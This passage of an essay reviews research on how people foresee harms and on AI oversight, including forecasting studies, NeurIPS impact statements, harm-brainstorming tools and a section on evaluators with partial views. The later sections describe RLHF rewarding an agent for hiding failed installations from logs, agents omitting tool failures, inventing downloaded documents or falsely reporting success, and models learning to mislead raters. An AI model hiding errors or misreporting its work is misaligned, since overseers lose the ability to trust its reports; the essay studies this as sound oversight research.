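Much of this research concerns rare events, such as elections and serious illnesses. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary days. For a week, 209 adults in Australia predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, using scales from 0 to 100. During the day, they received up to nine phone prompts asking how they felt at that moment.

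Participants' predictions for the next day were close. They overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6. In the evening, their rating of the whole day's negative feelings matched what they had predicted. They could also tell good days from bad ones in advance, since they tended to feel worse than usual on days when they had expected to.

In a second study, 69 Stanford students and alumni named the event they were least looking forward to each morning for two weeks. They expected their negative feelings to average 1.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, and later reported an average of 1.71. They also enjoyed these events slightly more than they had expected.

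Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are reasonably good at forecasting their feelings in everyday life and that their errors are small. Their results support this for single days and events, but less so for whole weeks. At the start of the first study, participants predicted an average of 39.7 for negative feelings over the coming week. Their answers during the week averaged 23.7, so they expected about two-thirds more unpleasantness than they reported. The gap was half as large when they rated the whole week afterwards, which again shows how much the measured bias depends on the question asked.

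### Why this doesn't explain careless approval

The impact bias cannot explain why overseers approve harmful actions, because an overseer who exaggerated how upset a harm would make her should refuse too many requests, not too few. The women in the speed-dating experiment were also too pessimistic, expecting to enjoy their dates less than they did. The research shows that people predict their feelings imperfectly, but it does not show that overseers feel too little about harm.

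Predicted feelings can reflect the size of a harm, and the speed-dating experiment doesn't show otherwise. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* describes an experiment by Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James in which some people read a short summary of a newspaper article and predicted how sad the whole article would make them. They expected to be sadder about 10,000 deaths than about five. People who read the whole article did not show that difference, which is an example of scope insensitivity. An overseer who asked herself how sad a disaster ought to make her might therefore respond to its size better than one who relied on how she felt while reading about it.

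Overseers also have to predict effects on other people, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Walsh and Ayton's second study, people who read about kidney disease and imagined it happening to someone close to them predicted a happiness of 3.09, lower than the 3.83 that people in the first study predicted for themselves. But in earlier work, Walsh and Ayton found that people expect an illness to affect their own happiness more than other people's. Perhaps people worry more about a partner or a sister than about a stranger. The earlier work also found that people overestimated the effect of illness on both themselves and others, so it gives no reason to think that overseers would underestimate a stranger's suffering.

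Choosing more empathetic overseers may not make these predictions more accurate. In *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, people guessed how another person would value various health and lifestyle items. Their scores on an empathy questionnaire did not significantly predict how accurate their guesses were.

A more basic difference is that participants in forecasting experiments are told what will happen. The students knew they were imagining kidney disease and only had to say how it would feel. The manager first has to realise that a deletion today could mean a missing letter in three months. Being able to predict the family's feelings won't help her if she never thinks of the recall.

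One explanation for poor forecasts might still apply to her. According to The Harvard Crimson, Gilbert and colleagues wrote that people tend to imagine the certain features of an event and leave out those that are merely likely. Lower storage costs are a certain result of the deletion, while a recall is only a possibility. The experiments on feelings do not test whether people imagine the effects of an action in the same way, but if they do, overseers will tend to miss the uncertain harms they are there to prevent.

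### Do people think about distant events more abstractly?

Construal-level theory, also from psychology, seems to fit oversight better. It says that people think about things more abstractly when they are further away in time or space, less likely to happen, or about people less like themselves. A year before a friend's wedding, someone might think about love and well-dressed guests. The day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. If the theory is right, a manager might see a deletion with effects months away as "reducing storage costs" rather than erasing the address of a family with a faulty heater.

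The early evidence looked strong. In 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 ordinary things, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". People who imagined doing these things next year chose the abstract description more often, by 0.92 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a random person from the next-year group would choose more abstract descriptions than a random person from the tomorrow group about 74 percent of the time.

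Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment with 2,941 people and found a difference of only 0.08. The corresponding figure is about 52 percent, where chance would give 50. Their study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data.

The study was part of a larger project in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. An earlier experiment with 68 students in New York had found that people also thought 0.55 standard deviations more abstractly about activities in a distant city. In the new project, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations for a distant city and 0.03 for unlikely events. When people imagined someone unlike themselves, they chose descriptions that were 0.27 standard deviations less abstract, but this difference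 disappeared once the researchers allowed for how positive or negative the descriptions sounded.

All four experiments used the same questionnaire. Calderon and colleagues had tried five measures of abstract thinking, and only this one worked as intended when they directly asked people to imagine events more abstractly or more concretely. They also didn't test whether distance changes what people do.

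A second project tested the theory more widely. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a psychology conference, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate.

Overseers may still neglect harms that are months away because they lack facts or don't care. But there is now little reason to think that distance itself makes people picture a harm less concretely, so rewording a prompt to make a harm sound closer is not a promising remedy.

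### Asking someone who has been through it

Surrogation has better support, but its usefulness depends on the outcome being predicted. Bownds (2009), in a blog post about the speed-dating experiment, quotes Gilbert and colleagues as saying that another person's report is the better guide when people differ little in their reactions and make large errors in imagining them. For example, if people's predictions of their own feelings are usually off by 20 points, a stranger's report will do better when two people's reactions to the same event usually differ by less than that. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) gives "What's your favorite number?" as a question on which surrogation would fail, because people's answers vary so widely.

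In later work funded by a grant from the National Science Foundation, Gilbert's team found that reports from strangers were as useful as reports from friends, although people expected friends' reports to be more useful. The team also found that people in a Korean sample made too little use of such reports.

For an overseer, the best person to ask is usually someone who was affected by a similar decision. Suppose the appliance company had once deleted customer records and then struggled to carry out a recall. It could show the manager a short account from a customer who never got a recall letter, or from the employee who had to look for the missing addresses. Reading it would make her think of recalls, and she would learn how serious the consequences had been. Such an account gives the overseer a new fact but does not improve her imagination. The same is true of hindsight feedback, in which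 people rate an action after seeing how it turned out.

One person's account can be misleading when serious harm is rare. If one in a thousand faulty heaters leaks gas, 999 of every 1,000 households that missed the letter could honestly say missing it made no difference. An overseer who heard from one of the 1,000 at random would almost certainly conclude the deletion was harmless. She needs to hear from the household with the leak and know how rare such leaks are.

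Reports of happiness can also make a harm look smaller than it is, because people adapt to terrible things. Damaging someone's kidneys is a serious harm even if she later rates her happiness at 6.5, because she may still spend 12 hours a week on dialysis. An overseer therefore needs to know what people lost as well as how they felt a year later.

Surrogation is hardest to use when an outcome is new. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't imagine what a completely new and life-changing experience, such as becoming a parent, will be like for them. Mathony and Messerli looked for signs of this in earlier forecasting studies. The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for such experiences and 0.70 for more ordinary ones, so novelty seemed to make no difference. However, only four studies covered life-changing experiences, and those experiences were new only to the people making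 the predictions, who could have asked others about them, as someone considering parenthood can ask parents.

People reviewing the first AI model with a dangerous new ability can't get a first-hand report of what happens after such a model is released, because none has been released before. They could talk to people who have lived through something similar, such as hospital staff who worked through a cyberattack. But to choose a suitable comparison, they would first have to imagine what the new model might do.

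## NeurIPS impact statements: researchers asked to foresee harm

In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, required every submitted paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible consequences for society. The organisers wanted authors to consider benefits as well as "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". Reviewers could also refer a paper to a separate team of ethics experts.

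The requirement lasted one year. In 2021, the new organisers dropped the separate section and introduced a checklist that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" They said that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors could discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Roughly 10 percent of papers opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from the OpenAI paper on the language model GPT-3, whose authors included people who had mainly worked on analysing the model's ethical risks.

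### What the authors left out

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read 35 of these papers before the conference and found several recurring gaps. Some authors overlooked the people their technology might hurt, typically minority groups. They took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies or governments, and "harms" to mean anything that got in the way of using the technology.

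Others considered harm only in terms of war or mass disaster. Boyarskaya and colleagues cite three papers for the claim that the work "does not pose foreseeable risks regarding defense, security, and other sensitive fields". Researchers with theoretical papers sometimes declared themselves exempt. One paper described itself as "theoretical and conceptual in nature and so is its likely current broader impact". Another paper passed responsibility to users, on the grounds that whether the work did harm "really depends on the motivation of the users".

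Boyarskaya and colleagues did not report how many of the 35 papers had each gap. The same paper could also contain both good and bad reflection. The remark about users' motivation comes from a paper that they also quote approvingly for considering effects on researchers, engineers and society.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), a larger study by Nanayakkara and colleagues, suggests that researchers mostly wrote about harms that were already well known. According to Ashurst and colleagues, it found that 24 percent of 300 sampled statements mentioned bias and 19 percent mentioned privacy, but only 6 percent mentioned effects on labour.

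### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Boyarskaya and colleagues conjecture that people often fail to anticipate harms because of their "own failures of imagination". They take the phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who in 1962 described two ways forecasts go wrong. In their account, a failure of nerve keeps people from imagining entirely new discoveries and technologies, and a failure of imagination leaves them with too simple a picture of the future. They think AI researchers now have plenty of nerve, because these researchers treat almost any problem as one that AI could solve.

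Clarke drew this distinction differently. In *Profiles of the Future*, people who suffer a failure of nerve have all the relevant facts but cannot see where they lead. In a failure of imagination, people reason well from the facts they have, but the vital ones are still undiscovered. By his definitions, the manager who missed the recall with everything on her screen had a failure of nerve, while a failure of imagination is closer to missing facts.

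Boyarskaya and colleagues also quote David Collingridge's principle, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, that nobody can tell what will need changing in a technology while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. A NeurIPS paper usually appears while change is still easy. Its authors can still alter the method or hold it back, but nobody has yet used it to build anything that could hurt someone.

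Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of software that classifies the sentiment of a text. Researchers first developed it to assess product reviews, and others later used it to predict suicidal intent. If Collingridge is right, the first researchers lacked a fact that did not exist yet, and imagination could not have supplied it. That seems too strong to me as a general rule, because recognizing that something could happen is easier than predicting that it will.

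The researchers could have expected people to try the software on other kinds of text and asked what harm a wrong answer would cause there, even though they could not have known about the later use.

### Unable or unwilling?

Researchers also had reasons to play harms down. They wanted the conference to accept their work, and about a third of the papers had authors from both universities and companies. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may prefer to mention minor risks, or risks that don't threaten their own or their employers' interests. NeurIPS set no standard of quality for the statements, so a careful author gained little. In a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, which Ashurst and colleagues cite, nearly half of the authors finished their statement in under an hour, and only a small minority took two hours or more.

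The instructions also explain some of the gaps. NeurIPS told authors they could write that a discussion of impact was not applicable if their work was very theoretical. Authors opted out in a quarter of the theory papers, compared with 1 percent of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Those who did may simply have been following the rules. Funding bodies often ask for similar statements to hear about benefits, which may be why some authors wrote something like a sales pitch.

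An author who never thought of a harm and one who thought of it but left it out would have written the same statement, and Boyarskaya and colleagues had no comparison group to separate the two. A researcher could have tested this by randomly assigning authors to three groups. The first would write the usual public statement. The second would write in confidence and be paid for every plausible harm they named. The third would write the usual statement after reading a list of people whom the work might affect. If the second group named harms that the first left out, the authors had lacked the motivation to name them. If only the third group did, the authors had probably failed to think of them.

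Nobody seems to have run that experiment on NeurIPS authors. But researchers have tested several ways to improve foresight in other people, and some of those studies had a comparison group.

### Assuming the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The technique draws on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people came up with about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised premortems, later wrote that this kind of imagining improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 percent. But as *The premortem*, an online account of the research, points out, Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so nobody knows whether the extra ones were any good.

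In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and a colleague measured confidence instead. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had overrated the plan.

The best evidence that premortems change behavior comes from a master's thesis, Peabody's *Improving Planning* (2017). In one experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises with tight time limits. They used a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the rest. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls, fixated less and took no longer. But the cadets were looking for problems that would spoil their own exercise within minutes, while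 a NeurIPS author has to think of harm to strangers, perhaps years later, and may never hear about it.

An approval prompt could use this method by asking the manager, "It is a year from now, and this deletion has caused serious trouble. What happened?" She has run a recall before, so the question might remind her of recalls, but it would not help her connect the nightly copy with the 30-day limit on backups. Assuming a failure might also lead her to refuse harmless deletions.

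### Learning from past incidents

A different approach is to show people what has already gone wrong. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, argue that developers fail to imagine harms largely because they don't know about earlier ones. In 2015, a Google system tagged Black people as gorillas, and in 2021 a system at Meta labelled videos of Black men as primates. If the Meta team had not heard of the Google case, they could have learned of it from an incident database.

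Feffer and colleagues had 36 students in a graduate course on AI and society work with the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports on over 400 incidents. In an 80-minute class, each student looked through ten incidents, chose one, and wrote down who was responsible and who was harmed. Teams of four then found an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

Afterwards, two-thirds of the students said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course. Their views on which value was most urgent shifted from fairness, privacy and transparency towards safety and accountability. The study had no control group and did not test whether students could foresee harms from an unfamiliar system. The researchers suspect that the change in priorities reflected the contents of the database, which has many reports of self-driving car accidents. If so, a collection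 of incidents can lead people to focus on the harms that get reported.

Users of a large database also have to work out which incidents matter for their own product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) introduces a tool that helps with this. It compares a product with 2,034 past incidents, picks out the most relevant, and writes a scenario in which something similar goes wrong. For a digital wallet, it picked an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations.

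Twenty-one people with experience of AI drafted plans for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised their plans. They rated their own revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study again had no control group, and people who spend an hour or more improving a plan are likely to think it has improved.

### Harms suggested by a language model

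Other tools use language models to suggest harms that may never have happened. AHA! writes examples of how a proposed system could hurt particular groups, while ExploreGen suggests possible uses and sorts them by risk level under the EU's AI Act. These tools cover what a whole system might do, rather than simulating one particular action.

*Farsight* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative experiment on whether such suggestions improve people's own foresight. The tool it tested, also called Farsight, suggests uses for an AI application, people each use might affect, and ways it might harm them. It also shows news reports of related incidents. In the study, 42 Google employees, mostly software engineers and product managers, first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then examined a system for detecting toxic text, using either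 Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide based on existing methods. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms for the second summariser than for the first, and people who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. Those who had used the written guide listed about as many as before. All three groups had the same description of the article summariser, so missing facts about it cannot explain why the groups differed. The tools also changed where people began looking for harms. At first, most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started from who would use the summariser and what for.

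This is good evidence that people can have the facts and still miss harms they would think of with a little practice. It isn't conclusive, because each group had only 14 people and the researchers tested each group's change against zero rather than against the other groups' changes. Effort may also have affected the results. People found Farsight more helpful than the guide, and the researchers suspect that the guide tired some of its users.

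It is harder to say whether the extra harms were worth listing. Seven raters judged how likely and how severe the harms were, and their ratings showed no significant change in either. But the raters barely agreed, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, when one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, the three ratings for likelihood were 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale.

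A later tool, *ECHO* (2025), uses ChatGPT to write short scenarios about biased AI systems that address the participant as "you", for example as a patient or job applicant. Participants then choose the harms they see from a fixed list. This can show which harms people recognise when they are named, but not which ones they would have thought of without the list.

### Stories for people who don't care

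People who volunteer to test these tools probably care about harm already. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reach people who don't, so they advertised their study as one about evaluating machine learning in general. They classed only five of the 29 practitioners they recruited as already committed to responsible AI.

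Each participant looked for possible harms from their own project, first without help and then with two stories written by a language model. For some participants, the model wrote plain stories from a single instruction, much as in AHA!, and for the others it wrote "sticky" stories, meant to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, an AI system that schedules repairs learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift, and keeps postponing its maintenance until the lift traps the one disabled employee who depends on it. The system makes the same mistake about the lift that the agent made about the "unused" customer records.

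| | Time without stories | Time with stories | New categories of harm found with stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
| Sticky stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

One participant at first rejected the idea that his system could reinforce stereotypes. After reading a sticky story, he thought of his wife's country, decided that "this could be true", and added harms of that kind. He already knew about her country, so his earlier rejection looks like a failure to think of the consequence.

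But people who read sticky stories also spent three times as long on the task, so the stories may have worked mainly by holding their attention. The five committed participants did about equally well with either kind of story, so the others may have lacked interest more than imagination, though five people are too few to settle it. A fairer test of imagination would have kept everyone working for the same length of time.

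### Do longer lists lead to better decisions?

Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 of their participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described concrete changes, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. The three who had read plain stories reported vague plans or no changes. This is encouraging, but people who had done something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked what they reported.

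The Farsight study did not measure participants' decisions. One participant said that after seeing so many harms, they would rethink whether the feature was worth developing. Others felt anxious or overwhelmed because the tool showed them problems but not what to do about them. An overseer who can refuse an action is better placed than these participants were, but a long list of possible harms could still leave her unsure which ones justify refusing.

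In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people, working in teams, listed an AI system's benefits and risks and ways to reduce the risks. Some teams had an AI assistant that offered hints, grouped ideas and found related incidents. For a chatbot companion, the teams with the assistant found 96 risks and the teams without it found 80. Outside raters also judged the assisted teams' risks more plausible and more severe. For a system that allocates donor kidneys, the totals were 46 with the assistant and 42 without it, with little difference in quality. The researchers noticed that people tended to think of societal and long-term risks themselves, while the assistant mostly suggested faults in the model.

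They also asked participants how comfortable they would be using the system or recommending it to a friend or relative. Teams that had used the assistant were more comfortable with the chatbot (2.74 versus 1.97 on a five-point scale) and less anxious about it, although they had found more risks. For the kidney system, the assistant made no clear difference.

The greater comfort may be reasonable, because these teams had also found more ways to reduce the risks, but it could equally be false reassurance. One participant became more confident because the exercise showed "that engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks", although the chatbot was fictional and no one had mitigated its risks. With only three teams in each group, the difference could also come from one or two unusually optimistic teams. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an overseer who lists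 more harms will be more cautious.

To find out whether longer lists lead to better decisions, researchers would need cases whose outcomes they already know. They could give reviewers descriptions of older AI systems, some of which later caused serious harm, and test whether help with listing harms makes the reviewers better at stopping those systems and allowing the others. The reviewers must not recognise the systems, or they could answer from memory.

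The NeurIPS statements could also help show whether people foresee the *right* harms. They date from 2020, and some of the researchers' methods have since come into wide use, so someone could now compare the harms listed with the harms that followed. This comparison would not show whether an author who missed a harm had failed to think of it or had chosen to leave it out.

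## Evaluators who see only part of what an AI did

The people who missed harms in the Farsight study had a description of the system. People who rate AI systems during training often have less information. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up has usually not seen the web pages it read or the commands it ran. If that person rates bad work highly, the mistake may be due to missing information rather than a failure of imagination.

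Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this explanation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Earlier theoretical work on RLHF had assumed that evaluators see everything that happens, so they worked out what a model learns when evaluators see only part of it. They found that standard RLHF can reward the model for hiding its failures.

### Why hiding an error pays

The main example is an agent that sets up a computer. It installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, which lets other programs use the card for calculations. The evaluator sees only a log, where a failed CUDA installation normally leaves an error message. But the agent can add an option to its command that discards error messages.

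The analysis uses five quantities:

- s is the sequence of states, meaning everything that actually happened on the computer.
- o is the observation, meaning what the evaluator saw of it (here, the log).
- G(s) is the return, the total value of what happened by the evaluator's own standards.
- B(s | o) is her belief, the probability she gives to s after seeing o.
- P is the choice probability, the chance that she prefers one log to another.

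She can't rate s directly, because she hasn't seen it. Instead she averages the returns of everything that could have produced the log, weighted by her belief:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

When she compares two logs, she usually picks the one with the higher V, and a larger gap makes her choice more reliable:

P(o over o′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(o) − V(o′))))

β sets how reliable the evaluator is overall, and is 1 here. Suppose installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more, because the user would rather know. If a log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure.

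| What happened after the drivers were installed | What the log shows | True return, G | Evaluator's rating, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA succeeded | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stopped | Drivers succeeded | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Drivers succeeded, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers succeeded | −5 | −2 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table, but it gets a better rating than the failure the agent admitted. Its rating of −2 is the average of 1 and −5. The evaluator would prefer the hidden failure to the admitted one 88 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the time if she could see everything.

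Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that shows its errors is worth 3.5 points on average, and evaluators rate it at 3.5. An agent that discards them is worth 3, but evaluators rate it at 4.5. Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if evaluators had seen everything, so it trains the agent to discard errors. It would train the agent to show them only if evaluators were more than 83 percent sure that the installation had failed when the log was silent.

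Her belief may have been reasonable at first, but training makes it wrong. Once the agent always attempts CUDA and discards the errors, a silent log always means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it could rate it correctly without seeing any log, but they call this case unrealistic.

### Dirt under the couch

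Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. Scott Emmons, a co-author, gave an example in Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. As a child who wanted to go out and play, he could "clean" the house by sweeping dirt under the couch, so his parents thought it was cleaner than it was.

He could also carry his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents saw him working, but this took longer and disturbed their television watching. The paper calls such wasteful or disruptive proof of good work "overjustification."

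A simple identity connects both behaviours to RLHF:

average rating = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose that evaluators rate a worse way of behaving above the truly best one. They must either overestimate it more than the best one, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification when it comes with a loss of true value. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the behaviour that RLHF favours is not truly best and the truly best behaviour is not one that RLHF favours.

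The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons to learn from. It does not assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone. Emmons told Filan that the definition deliberately ignores what goes on inside the agent, which could learn to hide mistakes by trial and error.

Making evaluators more suspicious isn't a general solution. Suppose CUDA has only a one in ten chance of installing, so the agent ought to stop after the drivers. An evaluator who is 90 percent sure that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure rates that log at −4.4. An open attempt at CUDA averages −2.5, so RLHF trains the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail. A trusting evaluator does no better, because her ratings train the agent to make the attempt and hide the failure. With these payoffs, no level of suspicion leads to the right behaviour when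 the chance of success is below one in three.

Filan was less worried about overjustification because he liked the idea of a robot making an effort to keep him informed. Emmons agreed that overjustification was more of a trade-off than a new danger.

### Interpreting a rating by what the evaluator believed

A designer who knows what an evaluator believed can interpret her ratings differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating. Standard RLHF would reward the hand for being in front of the ball. A designer who knew about the mistake could instead treat the same rating as evidence that grasping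 the ball is good.

Even then, different values can sometimes produce the same ratings. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely and values success at 11 in both. If she instead valued it at 31 with errors discarded and −9 with errors shown, the average would still be 11. Her ratings would be identical, however many the designer collected, and a designer who inferred the second set of values would train the agent to discard errors.

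Lang and colleagues call what the ratings leave undetermined the ambiguity. It consists of every change to G that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible log. Sometimes there is no ambiguity, and the ratings determine G up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. This is true of their other installation example, in which a successful installation of the package NumPy leaves no message.

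Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four. A method given the evaluator's beliefs learned the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck, because ambiguity remained.

Nobody knows B exactly for real evaluators. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred return, but writing down a probability for everything that might have happened is infeasible in a complex task. Lang and Forré think it is more realistic to describe what people believe as a list of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. They suggest estimating those beliefs from the internal representations of a large AI model, perhaps after prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this proposal speculative,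 and their paper contains no experiments.

### Agents that don't mention a failed tool

Later experiments show that agents often leave failures out of their reports. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, where the user sees only the final report. They counted a report as deceptive if it implied success when the full record showed failure, a yes-or-no version of overestimation. When agents could not open the file they needed, they left this out of between 27.5 percent (GPT-4.1) and 97.5 percent (Kimi K2) of their reports. Some agents that could not download a document made one up and saved it in its place.

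How often models falsely report success depends heavily on what the user asks for. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models a request together with a record of a tool failing. The models falsely reported success in 22.8 percent of replies. Telling the models to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3 percent, and requiring separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8 percent. For GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 combined, the rate was 85 percent on tasks that forced a choice between answers, but close to zero when the user applied no pressure.

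The agent may sometimes be missing a fact too. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted values that their tools had not returned, or invented reasons for withholding them, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. This happened mostly when the tool's response did not indicate a failure. Agents that were told about the failure reported it honestly.

These experiments measured how models behave after training, so they can't show that the models learned this behavior from evaluators with a partial view. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on ratings from people who saw only its reports and the other on ratings from people who also saw the full record.

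### When the evaluator has seen everything

In Lang and colleagues' analysis, the evaluator's belief may be wrong, but she averages over the possibilities correctly and knows the value of each. Emmons told Filan that "belief" covers both how much evidence people have and how well they interpret it. He had been partly interested in AI systems that can work out things people can't, but he said the paper contains nothing precise about limited reasoning.

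Ratings can go wrong even when evaluators have all the evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged either a model's answers about a long passage, which they could consult, or programs, which they could run. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the reading task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 percent. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

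Lack of time may explain much of this. Evaluators had ten minutes for a program and three minutes for a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people cannot read that quickly. The models were also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters. As with the missed errors in summaries, the evaluators did not have to imagine a future event.

Evaluators sometimes consider what could happen beyond what they are shown. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of driving videos to help improve a self-driving car. Every video showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error. Some people had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it crash. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious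 videos, presumably because they expected a car that drove badly to get into trouble when it copied the fast driving, or soon after the clip ended.

The effect was small, each group had 46 people, and neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no introductory video. The crash also gave viewers new information about the car. The study therefore suggests that evaluators use what they know to predict what comes next, but it doesn't show how well they would predict without such information.

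### Two evaluators, one rating

An evaluator who lacks a fact and one who fails to trace a consequence can give the same rating. Suppose evaluators compare two ways for the appliance company's agent to cut its storage costs. Archiving the old customer records is worth 3 points. Deleting them is worth 5 if the addresses are stored somewhere else and −20 if, as in this case, they aren't.

Anna sees only the agent's summary, "removed unused records". She assumes that the company keeps its addresses elsewhere and puts the chance that the addresses are gone at 4 percent, so she rates the deletion at 0.96 × 5 + 0.04 × (−20) = 4. Ben sees the full record, but he trusts the backups and never works out that the addresses will soon be gone. He also puts the chance at 4 percent and rates the deletion at 4.

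Both evaluators prefer deletion to archiving with a probability of 73 percent. Their beliefs affect their choices only through V, which is the same for both, so more comparisons of these two options would not reveal the difference between the evaluators.

Clara might also give the same rating if she knows that the addresses will be gone but counts the loss as 1 point instead of 25. She may have failed to grasp the scale of the harm, or she may not care about it. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong that, without further assumptions, nobody can use a person's choices to learn both their values and how they make decisions.

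Whether the theory covers Ben's mistake depends on where the sequence of states ends. If it continues to a recall three months later, Ben, like Anna, has seen only part of it, and his poor forecast is a wrong belief about the rest. If it ends with the deletion, he has seen all of it, and under the theory the recall is not part of what he is rating.

Showing Anna the full record might change her rating, but Ben already has it, so his case needs a different remedy. To tell the two cases apart, the company would need to know what was on each evaluator's screen and what each evaluator believed. It could ask them, for example, where else the addresses are stored and for how long.

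Lang and Forré distinguish people who cannot see something from people who see it but cannot work out what it means. In one of their examples, an evaluator reads several programs in full but misses a security flaw in one of them. Her ratings are then compatible with values that reward security flaws. The solution is to add a program whose flaw she does notice. If she rates a valid program at 5 and an otherwise identical one with a visible flaw at −15, the designer can infer that a flaw lowers her rating by 20 points. The designer can then mark down the program whose flaw she missed, if the designer knows about that flaw.

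This solution works only if an evaluator recognises the problem at least once. If none of the company's evaluators thinks of a missed recall, their ratings contain no information about how bad it would be, and even a perfect model of their beliefs won't supply it. Somebody has to raise the possibility first, by asking about recalls or by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate.

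## Feedback given before and after the outcome is known

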